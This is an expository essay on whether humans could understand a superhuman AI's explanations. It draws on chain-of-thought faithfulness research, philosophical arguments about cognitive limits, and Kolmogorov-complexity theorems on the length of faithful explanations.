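# Whether people could understand a superhuman AI through its explanations

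## What it would mean to understand a more capable system

A superhuman system is a computer system that outperforms the best people at a given task, though it may be weak at others. Chess programs have been superhuman since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. As such systems spread from games into science and mathematics, researchers have begun to ask whether a system far more capable than its users could explain its reasoning, its conclusions and the meaning of its results in terms that people have or can learn. They also ask at what point that would stop being possible.

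The question matters to science because people can have correct results without understanding them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) imagines an oracle that answers every question correctly, with a vaccine or a proof, but never gives a reason. People would and should use the answers, but no one could explain why the vaccine works or continue the work if the oracle went away. The question also matters to oversight, because someone must be accountable for decisions about powerful systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that those who decide whether to train or release such a system must understand it well enough to answer for the decision, and that AI-written safety documents can look coherent when nobody has that understanding. Finally, the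 question matters to people who have to act on a system's advice. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes institutions that are starting to hand over judgment on matters such as military logistics and financial risk to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine.

### Neural networks and language models

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a chess position or a sentence, into numbers and pass them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. A network's weights are stored numbers that determine how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next, and they stay the same for every input. Its internal activity is the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, which change with the input.

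Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that developers choose a network's general design, the learning procedure and the data, and the procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The procedure itself is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course on machine learning often write their own version of it. It is harder to understand what the finished network computes. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of a value of 0.42 at neuron 456, which means nothing to anyone who reads it.

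A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is an output of the network, like the answer, and it may or may not correspond to the internal activity that led to the answer.

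### Result, reasoning and computation

A person who asks for an explanation may want to understand the result, the reasoning that led to it, or the internal computation that produced it. A chess position shows how much these differ. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) discusses a position in which most players would capture on the kingside with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

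Explaining the result means saying why the queen move is good, including what the regrouping achieves and why the opponent's replies fail. This explanation is about chess, and it would be equally good if a human had found the move. Explaining the reasoning means saying how the program arrived at the move, including which continuations its search examined and which it dropped. Explaining the computation means saying which patterns in the network's activity led it to favour the queen move in the first place. Someone could master the plan without knowing anything about the search, or trace every multiplication in the network without knowing why the move is strong.

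For a language model, the corresponding items are its answer, the reasoning its chain of thought is supposed to record, and the activity inside the network. Mathematicians have long dealt with a similar split, since a published proof rarely records how its author found it.

The computation is the hardest of these to explain. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three levels of transparency: the rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs, the way its parts carry out those rules, and what happens on a particular run. The paper holds that neural networks lack transparency at the first two levels, and that identifying the rules is impossible. That last claim looks too strong, because Zednik cites work that found representations of abstract properties inside trained networks, which is at least a start on identifying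 the rules.

Zednik follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour, and different people need different knowledge. If a bank uses a program to score loan applicants, the teller has to know what the income field and the risk score mean, while the engineer has to know which internal variables to change when the scores go wrong. The engineer's explanation would not give the teller the knowledge they need.

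### Checking, understanding and trusting

In a school contest in 1960, the mathematician Carl Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051 (83 × 97) without a calculator. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, gave up, started trying divisors one after another, and ran out of time (Pomerance, 1996, *A Tale of Two Sieves*).

Anyone who can multiply can check that answer in under a minute. The check is conclusive and says nothing about how someone might have found the factors. Now write the number differently:

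8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

This explains the factorisation and gives the reader a method, which they can now use to factor 9991 as 100² − 3², or 97 × 103. The method works for every odd number that has factors, because any product ab equals ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)². Someone who understands the method also knows when it is slow. Pomerance notes that it is quick only when the two factors are close together. For 8049, which is 3 × 2683, a search starting from 90² has to try more than 1,250 squares to find the factors, whereas trial division finds the 3 at once.

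Verification establishes that a result is correct, while understanding is the ability to use, extend and correct the result by oneself. Understanding comes in degrees, and other definitions differ slightly in emphasis. Heidari and Mohseni list three abilities: to explain a claim with its assumptions and limits, to challenge and if necessary reject it, and to keep the relevant skills without depending on one AI system. Barrett and colleagues would test whether a decision-maker can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. All of these are things a person does. The feeling of having understood is poor evidence of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theories often produce it. This makes it appealing to measure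 whether people perform better after a machine has taught them, a test that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988 and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes up.

People can also accept a result on trust, without checking it. Suppose a program outputs that 8053 is prime. There are no factors to multiply, so checking by hand means dividing by all 24 primes up to 89. Most people would accept the claim because the program has been right before. Patients accept a doctor's word on the same grounds, and one line of argument holds that relying on AI likewise requires only an established record of reliability. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a doctor understands the advice and can be questioned about it, while an AI result that no human understands leaves a gap in the whole community's understanding. They concede that people may act on such results anyway, as medicine used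 general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Their stronger argument, which I think is decisive for superhuman systems, concerns the record of reliability itself.

Accuracy on questions that people have checked does not guarantee accuracy in new domains, where a superhuman AI would be most useful.

### Faithful and plausible, complete and sufficient

An explanation of a system's reasoning or computation, unlike an explanation of a result, can be wrong about the system even when everything it says about the subject is true. Suppose a contestant asked to factor 8051 finds 83 by trial division, then notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49 and hands in only the solution that uses this difference of squares. That solution is correct and instructive, but it is a false account of how the contestant got the answer.

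Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what actually produced the result, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a system that has a separate component for writing explanations, which developers train on explanations that people wrote. This training rewards explanations that sound right, but doesn't guarantee that they match how the system made its decision. Demichelis mentions an image classifier that learned to identify wolves by snow, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. If such a component explained this classifier's decisions, it might well cite the animal's muzzle and ears. A user would find that convincing and have no warning that the classifier was about to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that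 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

The same distinction applies to chains of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process. This is hard to measure because there is no agreed way to infer a decision process from the numbers in the network, even though all of them can be inspected. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary across tasks and models.

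How much an explanation covers is separate from whether it is faithful. A complete explanation fixes the system's behaviour on every input. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses roughly this definition, asking for human-readable rules that describe a language model on all inputs. It argues that no such rules can exist, because they would amount to an expert system, the kind of rule-based program that came before modern neural networks, and expert systems have proved weaker than language models. The argument fails because the weakness of the rule sets people have written shows little about the ones they have not. In one sense a complete description already exists, namely the weights and the instructions for using them, but nobody can learn much by reading it. Demichelis compares such descriptions to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, drawn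 at the same scale as the empire it depicts, which later generations found useless.

A sufficient explanation answers the question a person has and may leave out the rest. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, states that handing over the algorithm alone would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. That explanation would cover a tiny part of the system's behaviour, but it has to describe that part accurately, and the court required an account of the procedure "actually applied".

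How much a person needs to understand depends on the purpose. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) observes that an explanation good enough for correcting a fault on the spot may omit connections that a curious person would want. Barrett and colleagues accept simplifications if someone has shown that they are true enough for the decision at hand. This standard is harder to apply to a superhuman system, because the person deciding may not know enough to ask the question that would have changed the decision.

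### Three ways of being ahead

A system can be more capable than a person because it has more facts, carries out longer reasoning, or uses concepts the person lacks. Schut and colleagues similarly divide superhuman ability into raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. These gaps usually occur together, but they make explanation difficult in different ways.

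A gap in facts is the mildest obstacle to understanding a more capable system. If the system recommends a drug based on forty obscure trials, it can list them, and a doctor can read each one. But reading them takes time, and the doctor cannot easily tell whether the list omits a trial that found the opposite. If a fact is new, the doctor also needs an independent way to check it.

A long argument can be hard to understand even when every step is simple. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s that four colours suffice for any map, a computer checked more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or only a demonstration that the theorem was true. Heidari and Mohseni say it was eventually accepted partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the checking program. An AI-written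 proof may not have a strategy that any human understands, even if another program has checked each line. The explainer then has to find a shorter argument or offer a summary, and the listener has to trust whatever the summary skips. A short argument exists for 8051, but for many results nobody knows whether there is one.

Shortening an explanation does not help a listener who lacks the concept behind it, because there are no words for the explanation to use. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, stripped of irrelevant information, that one can pass on to someone else to help with a task. For example, a person who has learned what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. Schut and colleagues think that conveying what only a machine knows may require new language, so in their own work with chess grandmasters they showed example positions instead of describing the ideas.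 Many of the ideas combined familiar chess concepts in ways that depart from traditional principles, which makes it hard to distinguish a new concept from a new use of old ones.

A child who can multiply but hasn't learned algebra can check that 83 × 97 = 8051, but won't understand how writing 8051 as 90² − 7² gives those factors until someone teaches the rule for a difference of squares. A few lessons will be enough, because the child is capable of learning the rule.

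## Philosophical arguments about what people could ever grasp

Philosophers disagree about whether an adult who met a far more capable mind would be like a child who can't yet follow algebra but can learn it, or like a rat that could never learn it, however long someone trained it. Some hold that a person can learn anything that anyone can explain. Others hold that the human brain has limits, like any other organ, and that some truths will always be beyond it. Many of the arguments were originally about extraterrestrials, apes and the problem of consciousness, and people now apply them to AI.

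### People as universal explainers

The astronomer Martin Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch replies that this "cannot be so". The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the passage, and Deutsch goes through his reasoning more slowly in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

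He starts with hardware. One simple machine can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. A brain is universal too, since a person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step. Brains therefore differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. They have done so for centuries with pencil and paper. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

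Deutsch argues that if a superior mind had a special organ for concepts, people who lack that organ could still gain its ability through an artificial device. He reasons that the organ would itself be a computer, linked to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

That leaves software, meaning the ideas and ways of thinking that a mind runs. If people had some inability that no extra speed or memory could cure, part of the world would be explicable only to superhumans. Deutsch considers that no better than an appeal to the supernatural, and writes that someone who accepts it might as well have kept the myth of Persephone. He concludes that people can understand whatever can be explained. He also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person, and that minds reach this ability in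 one jump.

In a literacy survey, roughly one in five American adults could not do things like total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with brain damage, if they took on the culture and habits of thought that the subject requires. He guessed that an ape could also have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons.

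The answer about the ape shows that the hardware argument establishes little about explanation. If an ape's brain could run a human mind, then suitable hardware isn't enough for understanding, because no actual ape understands quantum theory. An explanation has to work on the mind the listener already has. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its software half, where Deutsch offers a guess and a comparison with myth.

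### Concepts that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Closure depends on the kind of mind. A monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real, and nothing about them is supernatural. This directly answers Deutsch's comparison with myth, because a thing can have a natural explanation that a particular species cannot reach.

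McGinn expects people to have such gaps because minds are biological products with particular strengths and blind spots. He imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume believed human ideas are. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain anything that depends on them, such as why ice melts, though it might notice the melting and wonder about it.

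For people, McGinn's example is consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must account for conscious experience, but that nobody can find it by introspection. Anyone with the full theory would also understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of navigating by echoes. That seems to require knowing what the experience is like, which people cannot know. According to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), which opposes McGinn, he later treated the self and free will in the same way.

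In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) says it is a truism that human understanding has limits. His earlier work had divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which systematically elude them. The genes that let people grow arms also keep them from growing wings, and he expects that the biology of the mind likewise makes some kinds of understanding possible and rules out others. No amount of training will get a rat through a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because rats lack the concept. A differently built intelligence might easily solve what are mysteries to people.

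Chomsky also replies to Deutsch by name. He says the search for better explanations may well be infinite, but something infinite can still have limits. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences but none in Greek, and the square root of 2 is not among the infinitely many whole numbers.

Chomsky's comparison with arms and wings proves less than he suggests. A universal computer also has a fixed design, yet it can carry out any calculation that another computer can. A mind's fixed endowment can therefore limit it without ruling out anything that another mind could do. People can also understand an ability they lack. Chomsky mentions that people don't have the navigational abilities of ants and bees, but they can study how bees navigate and sometimes match them with instruments.

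The rat is a better example, since it lacks the concept itself. But rats also lack language, writing and schools. If people acquired general reasoning in a single jump, as Deutsch believes, there may be no similar gap between people and something more intelligent. Nobody has shown that there was a single jump, though, or that there could not be another.

Chomsky cites the history of physics as evidence that human understanding has a limit. For Galileo and Descartes, understanding something meant picturing it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, which Newton himself called a great absurdity. On Chomsky's reading, scientists then lowered their goal from making the world intelligible to having intelligible theories about it, and gradually forgot that they had done so. Yet physicists used Newton's theory, extended it to comets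 and tides, and eventually corrected it. If understanding is the ability to do those things, they understood gravity well enough, however odd it seemed. People might likewise be able to master a superhuman system's theory even if it struck everyone as absurd.

### Following the steps without understanding them

Deutsch's claim that a person can run any program is true, but it has little practical relevance to a large neural network. Google's language model PaLM has 540 billion weights, according to the physicist Matthew Schwartz's *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). It does roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a single word. A person doing one multiplication every second, without sleeping, would need about 17,000 years to produce that word, and would still not know why the calculation led to it.

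The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with a person who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies the point to Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them further. The participant adds that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, and so could have carried out any operation a computer can. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again.

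Another participant objects that Deutsch never equates computing with explaining. The objection is fair, because Deutsch allows that different abilities might have separate levels of universality and only tentatively assumes that they don't. But if explaining is more than computing, the fact that brains are universal computers no longer shows that people are universal explainers.

Time also limits what people can understand. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 possible trips through ten cities and more than 10⁷⁹ through sixty. Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but with every known method that always finds the shortest, the work grows explosively as cities are added. Deutsch concedes that solving many such problems would take longer than the universe will last, but he considers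 this a limit on speed, not on what people could think. A limit on speed can still prevent someone from understanding a result this year, just as a limit on possible thought would.

A long computation can have a short explanation, as the factors of 8051 showed. Whether a particular result has one is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about the length of explanations.

Deutsch's remedy of adding hardware to the brain also changes the question, which is about people with their present brains. The participant who gave the kindergarten example grants that a future version of himself with a much larger mind might come to understand anything, but that future self still could not explain it to him as he is now.

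### Translation and the nine-year-old

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that another mind's concepts could be wholly out of reach. A conceptual scheme is the set of categories through which someone understands the world. Davidson links schemes to languages, so a completely alien scheme would be a language whose speakers said largely true things that nobody could translate into our language.

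He argues that this makes no sense, because people have no grasp of truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had required any theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence, a statement like this: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words translate the German sentence. Nobody could supply such a translation for an untranslatable sentence, so nobody could say what would make it true.

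One might try to reach an alien language through an intermediate one. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no one can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood correctly.

Davidson thinks smaller failures of translation are harmless. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, either he has misjudged the boat or he uses the word differently. Listeners can work out which is more likely only because they agree with him about almost everything else. Similarly, a few untranslatable words make sense as exceptions among many translatable ones.

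Davidson's argument concerns speech, but a superhuman system can outperform people without speaking. A chess program can win games, and a physics program can make correct predictions, even if no one can say what either has learned. Davidson could reply that this shows skill but gives no reason to credit the program with concepts. People would still lack an explanation of why the predictions succeed.

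Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs his argument. Nagel takes Davidson to be committed to the view that people could conceive of anything that exists. He objects by describing people whose mental age stays at nine throughout their lives. Other adults can conceive of things that these people never will, and there could be minds that exceed ordinary adults by as much. A philosopher among these people who adopted Davidson's test would wrongly conclude that no truth lay beyond their language.

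The comparison with a permanent nine-year-old is better than the one with a rat, because the nine-year-old has a language and can be taught a great deal. Edward still finds Nagel's reply incomplete, because it explains why belief in inconceivable truths is natural but does not address Davidson's reason for rejecting them, his appeal to Tarski.

Edward's example does not depend on that dispute. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The child does not understand, and further tests show that the child can follow simple checkmates but will never be able to follow one like this. The child knows what a king and a move are, and the explanation uses no other concepts, so there is nothing to translate. So even if Davidson is right that every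 truth can be put into our language, there could still be truths that we would never understand.

Language models already write in human languages, but a model could put its reasoning into ordinary English, with every term defined, and its readers could still fail to understand it.

### Physics, cities and the science of intelligence

Schwartz thinks that people should give up on understanding AI in human terms. He bases part of his argument on size. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and a cat's has about 10 trillion. In 2022 language models were growing roughly tenfold a year, and he predicted that they would match the human brain in size within a few years and pass it by the end of the decade. He writes that no one expects to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why machines should then be able to explain things to us.

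Size is weak evidence here, and Schwartz himself says it isn't everything. The comparison is also weak because cats have no language, whereas language models learn from human writing. Schwartz describes one such model, Minerva, that explains its answers to college-level questions in words and equations. Google made it by training PaLM further on scientific text.

Schwartz's example from particle physics is more persuasive. Physicists identify unstable particles called top quarks from the debris of their decay. The traditional method looks for features that theory predicts, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks that learned from simulated collisions, without being given any of the theory, do significantly better. Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from such a network, but the network always outperforms those quantities alone. Schwartz argues that the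 network's power lies in what those quantities don't capture, and that this part will grow. He adds that physicists prize symmetry and good notation because these make problems manageable for human minds. A machine may not need them and may use more powerful concepts that people can never understand.

The remainder is real, but it need not contain a concept. It might consist of thousands of small corrections, each easy to state but together too many for anyone to hold in mind. The network's advantage would then be more like the checkmate that the child could not follow than like McGinn's electron. Schwartz also reports the opposing view of Mario Krenn and colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that knowledge on to a person. This is a reasonable test of whether a machine understands, but the result also depends on the person's ability to learn.

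How much people could never understand probably varies with the subject. Programs have found perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left, by working backwards from checkmate. Some of the wins run for fifty moves or more without any plan that a player can recognise. They may have no explanation beyond the exhaustive search, in which case a cleverer mind could not explain them either. A city plan, by contrast, has to be understandable to some degree, because a city whose residents cannot find their way around is a bad city. A treatment for ageing could work without being understandable, perhaps through hundreds of small interacting effects that no doctor could follow. A surprising move, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, might be beyond human understanding or simply new to players.

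*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is more hopeful about a different question, whether people could develop a science of intelligence. It notes that many biologists once wrongly thought life could never be reduced to chemistry and physics. It also argues that intelligence shows regularities. The brains that evolved to chip stone axes went on to design nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own principles. Researchers have already worked out parts of the subject, such as a precise account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

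The same essay compares intelligence to fire. People understand what fire is and how to control it, though nobody can predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float away. The essay cites Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its code by hand, as an AI that is fully understood. But it accepts that ChatGPT may remain hard to understand after decades of study, and may have no description that is both short and complete. So people could have a good general theory of intelligence and still fail to follow a particular system's reasoning.

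### What argument can settle

Past claims that something can never be understood have failed, but this is less encouraging than it looks. Finding an explanation refutes such a claim, but nothing could ever confirm it, so the record would contain only failures even if some of the claims were true. McGinn admits that the long failure to explain consciousness also proves little, since a new Einstein might yet restructure the problem. In a later book, McGinn (1993) says that his general hypothesis about human limits can't be demonstrated in the usual way, and he asks readers only for "mere respect".

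Philosophical arguments can show that the ability to run any program does not guarantee understanding, and that an evolved brain need not have an important blind spot. They cannot establish whether people could understand a particular result. If physicists fail to understand a superhuman system's theory, the theory may need a concept they cannot form, the system may have explained it badly, or the theory may be wrong.

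If even one person learns to use, extend and correct the theory, it was within human reach. Failure is harder to interpret but can still be informative, and Chomsky himself thinks experiments might help to locate the boundary of human understanding. The chess players in Edward's example found the child's limit by trying simpler and harder checkmates and seeing where the child stopped following, rather than by reasoning about the nature of children.

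## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

Mathematicians can set limits on how short an explanation could be without knowing anything about its reader. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because one line of code prints them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it contains no pattern that a program could use. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator, which adds the same fixed length to every program.

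### Why most behaviours have no short description

A bit has two values, so n bits of text can distinguish at most 2ⁿ behaviours. A lender who asks three yes/no questions can sort applicants into 2³ = 8 kinds. The lender can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lending policies. Only 255 strings of 0s and 1s are shorter than 8 bits, counting the empty one, so describing at least one of the policies takes 8 bits or more.

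Thirty yes-or-no questions allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, kinds of applicant. A policy can approve or reject each kind, so there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ possible policies. Some are simple, such as approving anyone who answers yes to more than half the questions. But listing a policy's decisions takes 2³⁰ bits, and fewer than one in a thousand policies have a description that is more than ten bits shorter. If a word carries about 10 bits and a person reads 250 words a minute, a typical policy's description would take about 300 days to read without a break.

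*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI by treating an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the system. If the explanation is less complex than the system by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the system, so the system would be no more complex than its explanation. The theorem holds even if they disagree on only one input in a billion, so a short explanation could still be right almost all the time.

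Rao also considers systems whose output changes gradually as the inputs change. One can explain such a system by dividing the range of each input into, say, ten intervals and giving one output for each combination. That takes 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10³⁰ for thirty. Rao claims that this exponential growth is unavoidable for all such systems. That can't be right, because a system that gives the same output for every input belongs to this class, and one sentence explains it completely.

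### Real systems are far from the worst case

There are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 100 characters made from 26 letters and the space. Most ways of assigning a yes or no to each text take about 10¹⁴³ bits to describe. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights can answer yes or no for every one of these texts, and its weights take up only 56 billion bits.

Trained networks are much simpler than the worst case because they learn from examples, and examples help only if cases have something in common. If a lender had set its policy with a billion coin tosses, someone who had seen the first million decisions could only guess the next. A network that does well on new cases must have learned some regularity in them.

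Even so, 56 billion bits is too much for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so this model would take 14 years. People can memorize even less. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. A few lines of code can generate all those digits, but knowing the code doesn't enable anyone to recite them, so even a short description may be very hard to use.

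A network's weights are one description of its behaviour, but a much shorter one might exist, and in general nobody can prove that it doesn't. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some particular text has no description of a million bits or less, and then print that text. The program would itself be a description of the text, far shorter than a million bits, so the proof would be wrong. Sound axioms therefore never yield such a proof. The counting argument establishes that most behaviours have no short description, but it can't identify a particular behaviour that lacks one.

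### An impossibility theorem for complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation of it, and the explanation is completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation, as they define it, is also complete, because it must determine the probability of every output.

In this framework, an AI is any program that assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each possible output y when it receives an input x. This covers language models, image generators and ordinary programs. Performance is measured by −log₂ Q(y|x), the number of bits of surprise at the right answer y. A probability of 1/2 for the right answer gives 1 bit of surprise, and a probability of 1/1024 gives 10 bits. An explanation for x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every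 output to any number of decimal places. The complexity of the environment depends on C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the input.

Suzuki and Wang require an interpretable explanation to be short, because people can read and remember only so much. They don't try to define interpretability beyond that, which is reasonable because ruling out all short explanations also rules out all interpretable ones.

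For every AI, input and output, the theorem gives

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed to store a character, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. Roughly, the surprise and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the answer. Suppose the shortest program for an answer has 10,000 bits and the AI gave that answer a probability of 1/1024. Leaving aside the constant, a completely faithful explanation must then have at least about 9,960 bits. Averaging over inputs and answers gives the same relation for a whole task.

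The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer. Each possible output gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability. If four outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 are enough to identify their segments. More likely outputs get shorter codes, and an output with probability Q needs about −log₂ Q bits.

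A fixed decoding program takes the input, the explanation and the code for the right answer. It computes the probabilities from the explanation, lays out the segments, finds the one that matches the code and prints the corresponding answer. Together, the decoder, the explanation and the code form a program that produces the answer from the input. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends. The shortest program that produces the answer from the input can't be longer than this one, which gives the inequality.

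The argument is sound, so its practical importance depends on whether real environments are complex in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can realistically compute this. As evidence that real environments are complex, they point out that computers could not generate text well until large language models arrived. But this is evidence about the programs people managed to write, and an environment is simple if a short program for it exists, even if nobody has thought of that program.

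Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, so some tasks that people find extremely hard are simple by this measure. Given enough time, a short program could find the best move in any chess position by examining every continuation. Another could find the shortest proof of any provable statement by trying every text in order of length. The theorem therefore sets no useful limit on explaining a system that plays perfect chess or finds the shortest proofs.

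The limit is also weak for any single answer. A program can contain the answer it has to print, so the answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length. A yes/no decision on a loan is only about one bit long, so the theorem doesn't rule out any explanation of it.

The limit becomes much stronger for an explanation of a whole system, because one can treat a long list of questions as a single input. Suppose a system stores the phone numbers of a million people, each made of seven random digits. Each number takes about 23 bits, so a complete explanation of the system needs about 23 million bits, or more than two million words. Yet a phone directory is easy to understand. Anyone who knows that it lists names alphabetically, with a number beside each, can use, extend and correct it. The theorem measures how much information an explanation must contain, but much of that information may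 be facts that people can look up when they need them.

Variation that the AI can't predict doesn't lengthen the explanation either. If 1,024 wordings of an answer are equally likely, the choice among them adds 10 bits to both the answer's complexity and the AI's surprise. An explanation has to be long only if the AI confidently predicts information that no short program could generate. Suzuki and Wang prove that there can be any amount of such information. Their example is an environment whose only correct output is one long, patternless text. The proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs in language or medicine.

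If a task does contain a lot of such information, allowing small errors won't make the explanation much shorter. An explanation that reproduces the AI almost exactly is a complete explanation of a slightly different AI, and the inequality applies to that one too. A short explanation would have to be noticeably worse than the AI at predicting the right answers. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

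### Yampolskiy's broader claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches more pessimistic conclusions in Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted domains, and agrees that people can fully explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

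His main example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. Listing all hundred with their weights would help nobody. He argues that citing only the two most important would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

A short explanation can sometimes fully account for a decision. Suppose a system scores an applicant on 100 facts and requires 100 points for approval. If the two main facts gave the applicant 20 points and the other 98 could add at most 70, the applicant would have been at least 10 points short whatever the other facts were, so the two main facts fully account for the refusal. If the other facts could have added 90 points, an explanation that gave only the two main facts would leave something out. Which case applies depends on the applicant and the system.

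Yampolskiy also uses the counting argument. He represents a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a number, and notes that no method can compress every number without losing information. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that a capable system's decisions are among the numbers that can't be compressed. He adds that a system limited to explainable decisions would make worse ones. That follows only if the best decisions have no short explanation, which is what he set out to show.

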